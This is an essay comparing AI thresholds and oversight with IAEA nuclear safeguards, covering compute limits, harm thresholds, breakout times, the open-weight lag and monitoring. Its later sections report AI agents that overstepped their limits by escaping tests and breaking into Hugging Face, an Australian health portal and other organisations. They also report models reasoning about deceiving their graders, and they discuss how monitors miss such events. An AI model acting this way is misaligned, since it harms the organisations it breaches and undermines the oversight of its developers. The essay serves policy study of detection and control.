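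The wording closely resembles "cannot be excluded" in the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity, which von Knebel identifies as a key concept of safeguards. Both rules apply before anyone has proved that the danger is real, which is sensible because proof of a working bomb or a working cyberattack on a power grid would come too late.

The doubt about Astra differs from the doubt about plutonium, though. Everyone agrees what 8 kg of plutonium is, and the open question is whether a particular country's engineers could make it explode. Physicists elsewhere can examine that without asking the country. With Astra, the open question was what the model could do, and OpenAI owned the model, designed most of the tests and wrote the definition of Critical. Another company could test an equally capable model less thoroughly, find nothing alarming and conclude that it had ruled out the danger.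 An inspector with a poor scale might also miss some plutonium, but a second inspector with a better one would find it.

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a fine distinction but a consistent one, because a model can speed up an expert team without enabling a new kind of weapon. But an outsider can't check how close the model came to the threshold, whereas a store holding 7 kg of plutonium is visibly 1 kg short of an SQ.

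Companies can also keep a level and change what follows from crossing it. Semafor reported that when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, researchers can measure directly whether AI helps people do something difficult. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind that work with viruses requires. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had the internet but no AI. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, against 6.6% in the group without.

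Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The groups differ by only one success, so the trial provides little evidence about the direction of the effect. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the success rates, so AI might have cut the success rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

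Hong and colleagues also made a post-hoc estimate, outside the planned main comparison, by pooling the results of the separate tasks. It suggested that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data, but its interval still includes 1, which would mean no effect. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices at most a modest advantage, since a tenfold benefit would almost certainly have shown up.

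The result is much weaker evidence about later models. If the trial had found a large benefit, nobody would need to repeat it, because newer models are unlikely to be much less helpful than their predecessors unless developers block the help. But a finding of little benefit becomes outdated as models improve. Nuclear results don't become outdated in this way. The American test of 1962 showed that one type of reactor-grade plutonium can explode, and if physicists prove that some smaller amount can't, that will also stay true.

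Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow. The results came out in February 2026, more than half a year after the release of the models the novices used. By October, no comparable laboratory trial had tested a 2026 model. Inspectors who waited for this kind of evidence would always be judging a model older than the one on sale.

The trial's result is also specific to novices, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's view of Mythos 5, which concerned well-resourced groups. The SQ is specific too, because SAGSI set its values for one kind of adversary, a country making its first explosive. But AI developers would need to agree on the user, the time available and the other tools at hand before "uplift" meant the same thing at two companies.

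### Deaths and dollars

State laws put a number on the resulting harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

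Other legislation has copied the same figures. The amended RAISE Act uses the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026), a federal bill, repeats both figures.

New York's original act set the bar for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, and used the same $1 billion figure. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the act's sponsor then agreed on a compromise that borrowed much of the Californian text. The negotiation lowered the casualty bar by almost half, with no new evidence about what AI can do.

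Companies set their thresholds much higher. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That is at least 20 times California's casualty figure and 100 times its damage figure, while the dispute over the significant quantity of plutonium is over a factor of two to eight. The gap shows that only the drafters' choices fix the number, though the company and the state don't necessarily disagree, since a company may keep its strictest safeguards for the largest disasters.

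Deaths are easy to count afterwards, and insurers can put a value on damaged property. It's harder to decide whether a model "materially" contributed to the harm. SB 53 excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in a substantially similar form, so a court might have to ask what an attacker could have done with a search engine alone. Hong and colleagues tried to answer that question with 153 volunteers and a control group, but didn't get a clear result.

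The wording also leaves out harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds of $10 million each, the losses would total $10 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The IAEA's annual material balance, by contrast, is meant to catch small thefts that add up.

The most important difference from the SQ is that harm thresholds describe an outcome, which an inspector can't find in a data centre. If 8 kg of plutonium disappears from a store, the IAEA has a problem that day, even if nobody ever makes a weapon from it. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A stolen copy that the thief hasn't yet used could be the AI equivalent of the missing plutonium, but the developer wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground.

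In August 2026, after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported the request.

Lawmakers have therefore set numbers for the computation used to train a model and the harm it could cause, but left companies to decide how much capability is dangerous. SB 53 requires each large developer to define its own capability thresholds, publish them and follow them. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It's as if the IAEA let each country choose its own significant quantity and then checked that the country kept to it. The law stops a company from quietly ignoring its own rules, but it doesn't make different companies' rules comparable.

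### The case for numbers without a physical basis

A threshold can be useful even if nothing in nature fixes it. Scher and colleagues argue that treaties often include numerical caps because caps prevent disputes over vaguer wording. Their example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A test of 151 kilotons is physically almost the same as one of 149, but a government that conducts it has clearly broken its promise.

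A threshold also makes someone act by a certain point. No physical constant sets OpenAI's Critical level, yet reaching it led the company to pause work and restrict access to a product it wanted to sell. A vague promise to be careful would have been easier to reinterpret. Compute limits are useful in a similar way, since a company planning a run of 2×10^26 FLOP knows before it starts that SB 53 will apply. For that purpose, the 10^26 limit only has to be low enough to include the dangerous models, even if it isn't the exact point at which models become dangerous, but the drift makes it harder to meet that requirement.

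Lawmakers can respond by revising the number. They have given that power to quite different people:

- In the EU, the European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament.
- In New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), regulators can write rules that shape how the law works.
- In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can make them.
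- Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

An earlier version of SB 53 offered a faster route by letting the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. Lawmakers replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor signed the bill in September 2025, and the first recommendations are due 15 months later. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer would by then need only about a quarter of the original amount, or about a tenth if it falls by a factor of 6. The Department must, however, consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and IAEA safeguards also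 depend on outside verification.

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further AI legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so other states may copy or change California's numbers.

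The significant quantity (SQ) was partly negotiated, so it would be unfair to expect AI thresholds to rest on physics alone. Exemptions that diplomats agreed on may have shaped the SQ's round tonnages, and a wish to sell reactors helped to set the 20% enrichment line. The SQ has still worked as a planning tool for almost 50 years.

The negotiators had much less room for error, however, because physicists on every side knew roughly how much plutonium a chain reaction needs. A value of 8 g or 8 tonnes would have been absurd. Critics of the 8 kg figure argue for 4 kg or 1 kg. Limits on training compute already range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 10,000, and no experiment has shown which end is closer to the truth.

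## How long AI misuse or escape takes, and how soon it is noticed

An inspection gives useful warning only if breaking the rule takes longer than noticing the breach. Nuclear inspectors can use the IAEA's conversion times to see how long they have, from about a week for plutonium metal to a year for natural uranium. AI has no agreed equivalent.

In 2025, Brundage applied the idea of breakout time to AI. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that governments would have time to negotiate in a crisis. Brundage thought some specific but important change in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds. But he added that the most dangerous activities might take months or more, and that "we just don't know yet."

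Considering training and copying separately removes some of the uncertainty. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and we can calculate a minimum time for it, but that minimum doesn't apply to someone who copies a finished model.

### Training a model in secret

The hidden warehouse of 5,000 H100s from the earlier examples can do at most 4.3×10^23 FLOP a day. Dividing a threshold by that figure gives the least time the warehouse would need to reach it. Training commonly runs at about half of peak speed, which doubles the time.

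| Target | FLOP | Time at peak speed | Time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty's limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 5.6 hours | 11 hours |
| MIRI draft treaty's limit on any training run | 10^24 | 2.3 days | 4.6 days |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 23 days | 46 days |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act threshold | 10^26 | 231 days | 463 days |

Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume that everything is ready. They leave out the time needed to prepare the building, power supply and training data, because a government could do all that before taking any chips.

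For the largest runs, inspections could keep to the intervals used in nuclear safeguards. If a government took 5,000 chips from a registered data centre, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 231 days, so inspectors who counted the chips every three months would visit at least twice before it ended. A run of 10^25 FLOP could start and finish between two monthly visits on fixed dates. Unannounced visits would help, as they do with plutonium. If inspectors came at random about once a month, the chance of at least one visit would be 54% within 23 days and 79% within 46 days. The IAEA's one-year goal for natural uranium would be too slow for every run in the table except the largest one at half speed.

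These odds depend on a registry. An inspector who finds empty racks at a listed site can tell that 5,000 chips are missing, but inspectors won't visit a warehouse that isn't in the registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommended tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart thought inspections could start immediately if governments gave access, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed.

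The time also depends on how many chips the violator controls. Scher and Thiergart expected a government that broke an agreement to spread its training over several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites could do 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. The same calculation gives the number of missing chips that should concern an inspector. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within 30 days takes at least 39,000 H100s, and reaching 10^25 takes at least 3,900. If a full monthly count found only 1,000 chips missing, nobody could have used them to reach 10^25 FLOP since the last count. This is about as close as AI comes to pairing a significant quantity with a timeliness goal.

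A government could also break the rules openly by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre. With 100,000 H100s, it could then reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days, and with a million, in little more than a day. To keep that threshold a year away, as the Iran agreement tried to do with a bomb, a country could own no more than about 3,200 H100s. Leading developers already train on many times that number, so in the countries that matter most, the expulsion would be almost the only warning.

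Small amounts of hidden work are easier to catch in time. In the earlier example of a declared site with 5,000 chips, about 0.8 million chip-hours a month were unaccounted for, enough for about 1.5×10^24 FLOP at half of peak speed. An operator who hid that much time every month would need almost seven months to reach 10^25 FLOP at that speed, or between three and four months at peak speed. Inspectors who balanced the chip-hours monthly would see the gap at least three times before then, though they might not have settled whether slow software explained it. Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation, which they acknowledge is difficult with most ways of checking what chips do.

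These times will shrink as training becomes more efficient. Even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett reported, the warehouse's 231 days would become 77 within a year. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took eleven times as much computation, though it labels that figure speculative. The warehouse could do the computation for Kimi K2.5 in 13 days at peak speed or 27 days at half speed. A secret project would need comparable data and skill, and failed attempts would add time, but monthly inspections would already be too infrequent to rule out such a run.

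### When the model already exists

A finished AI model needs no conversion. Copying a 1 TB file over a fast connection takes about 2.2 hours, and a few chips are enough to run the copy. A country that stole plutonium metal would still need 7–10 days to convert it for use in a weapon.

Changing a finished model doesn't take long either. The warehouse could put 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model in an afternoon. In this respect, a capable model that anyone can download is like Iran's 60% uranium, for which Goldston estimated that 99% of the centrifuge work was already done.

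Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard each would be to reverse. He considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible. Containing such a model would mean monitoring even small clusters that could run it. He concludes that not training the model would be far easier.

The time between obtaining a model and doing harm with it varies greatly with the harm, and it can be short for cyberattacks. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A biological attack would still require laboratory work, and the novices in Hong's trial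 mostly failed at such work with or without AI. An AI version of the conversion-time table would therefore need a row for each harm, and some of the slow steps would happen in laboratories that AI inspectors never visit.

### The open-weight lag

The best-measured delay in AI is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability.

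*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the cyberattack abilities of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole company networks, including one that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

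Other estimates suggest that the lag isn't shrinking steadily. By October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on its cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, a later open model from Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but did much worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private tests, suggests that they do so by almost a factor of two. AISI warned that its own result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

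AISI calls the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. Network owners can use it as a rough deadline. An attack that only the best closed model can carry out today may be available to anyone in about half a year, through open weights that have no safeguards and cannot be recalled.

The lag does not work as a conversion time. The IAEA's figure is the time one country needs to turn material it already has into bomb components, whereas the lag is how long another company takes to build a comparable model and choose to publish it, which requires no one to break a rule. The IAEA also deliberately picks short times, but the lag is an average over models and tests, so some abilities will spread sooner. The lag is counted from the closed model's public release, although the developer may have been running the model internally for months. If the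 Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the lag would grow even though models would be no safer from theft, and a single theft could cut it from months to hours.

### How long detection took in 2026

Dates from three cases in 2026 show how long people took to notice that AI models had broken into computer systems. In all three, the models were working on tasks their developers had set, but the developers hadn't intended the break-ins.

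The dates for the attack on the AI company Hugging Face come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The dates for the Medicare portal, an Australian government website with health statistics, come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates for Anthropic's incidents come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The table counts days from the first breach. Anthropic gives only the month of its first breach, so its count starts at the end of April.

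| Case | First breach | Developer identified it | Developer told the victim | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July (5 days) |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September (98 days) |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | April | 24 July (at least 85 days) | 27 July (at least 88 days) | 30 July (at least 91 days) |

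Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed on its own. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

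Nobody in the Australian government noticed for twelve weeks that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health portal. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email officials about it for another 29 days. They opened the email a day later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after that. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

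In Anthropic's case, much of the delay seems to have come from nobody looking. The company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest incident had been in those records since April. The two victims that Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing.

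OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but didn't stop them for good. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders can't fully check this account, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

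These delays are short by nuclear standards. The IAEA learned of South Korea's last undeclared enrichment experiments after about four years. But the table contains only breaches that someone eventually found, so the typical delay may be longer. The delays are also long compared with the events themselves. OpenAI's agents took three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, and the company took another nine days to work out that they had done it.

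### Which paths leave time to act

Inspections can prevent harm if

T > D + R

where T is the time the forbidden act takes, D is the time until someone notices and R is the time it takes to respond. Cochran's complaint about the IAEA's goals was that T is 7–10 days for plutonium metal, while D alone can be a month.

For a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 5,000 registered chips, T is at least 231 days. Random visits about once a month have a 95% chance of revealing the missing chips within 90 days, which leaves governments at least 141 days to respond. If the chips ran at half speed, governments would have just over a year. That is a comfortable margin if they act quickly, but the IAEA's Board took about 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after inspectors lost access, and even the slowest AI path in the table below would finish in that time.

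| Path | Time it takes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 5,000 registered H100s | At least 231 days | Monthly or quarterly chip counts |
| Hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on the same chips | At least 23 days | Frequent unannounced counts, with luck |
| Open breakout to 10^26 FLOP with 100,000 declared H100s | At least 12 days | A response that governments agreed in advance |
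| 10^23 FLOP of further training of an existing model on 5,000 H100s | At least 5.6 hours | Control over who has the model |
| Theft of 1 TB of weights over a fast connection | About 2.2 hours | A cap on outgoing data, or an automatic alarm |
| Publication of the weights | Over at the first download | A decision not to publish |
| Agents leaving a test and breaking into another company | 3 days in July 2026 | Better containment, or an automatic alarm |

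Visiting inspectors could catch only large training runs in time, and they have less time to spare as training gets cheaper. For anything else, governments and developers have to prevent the act or rely on automated detection.

A developer can choose to make theft take longer. The cap of 1 GB a day on outgoing data mentioned earlier would delay an outside thief for 1,000 days, longer than any conversion time in the IAEA's table. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 could still run models for customers, but it would exchange data with other groups too slowly to take part in a large training run efficiently. Engineers would have to build and maintain these delays, whereas turning plutonium into weapon parts takes time anyway.

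### Whether automatic monitoring is fast enough

One view is that detection takes weeks because it depends on people, while software can check every step an AI agent takes as it works. If so, the months in the 2026 table are a poor guide to how quickly detection could happen.

Some evidence supports this. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn of the breach until July. Hugging Face also used an AI model in its defence, the open-weight GLM-5.2 according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open release helps attackers catch up, but in this case it also helped a victim.

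OpenAI has since set a goal for its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and actions, to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't conclusively dismiss the warning in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. The company says that if the present system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

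Responding within an hour would be quick enough for some of the fast paths. If staff cut the line after an hour, a thief copying weights over the same fast connection would have 450 GB of the 1 TB, or about 42 MB with the cap in place.

OpenAI's claim about July is weaker than it sounds because the company tested the monitor on an attack it had already studied. The harder problem in June and July was that people let the tests continue, or restarted them, after alarms went off. Even an hour can be too long. Fifteen computers had already run the harmful package in Anthropic's case when the registry removed it, and the model used one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

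False alarms make the staff's job harder. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review involved a breach. Suppose a monitor caught all six and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others. It would raise about 141 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real. A rule that stopped work at every doubtful alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate testing, and staff would be tempted to relax it.

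The monitors also depend on what a model reveals. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, and OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its monitors see. OpenAI says Astra, released two months later, is harder to monitor. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is more hopeful and says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the Next Web article, called that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

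All these monitors belong to companies that want to catch their own models. An international inspector might face an operator that does not, and Brundage expects that it will be very difficult to tell whether a company has switched off an important safety feature that was slowing down its research. He hopes trustworthy "AI auditors" could one day do this checking, but thinks nobody yet knows for which risks that would work. A government could also disconnect a monitor, as Iran did when it removed the IAEA's equipment in 2022. If the monitor reported every few minutes, inspectors would know within minutes that it had stopped, but the shorter paths in the table might still be over before they reached the site.
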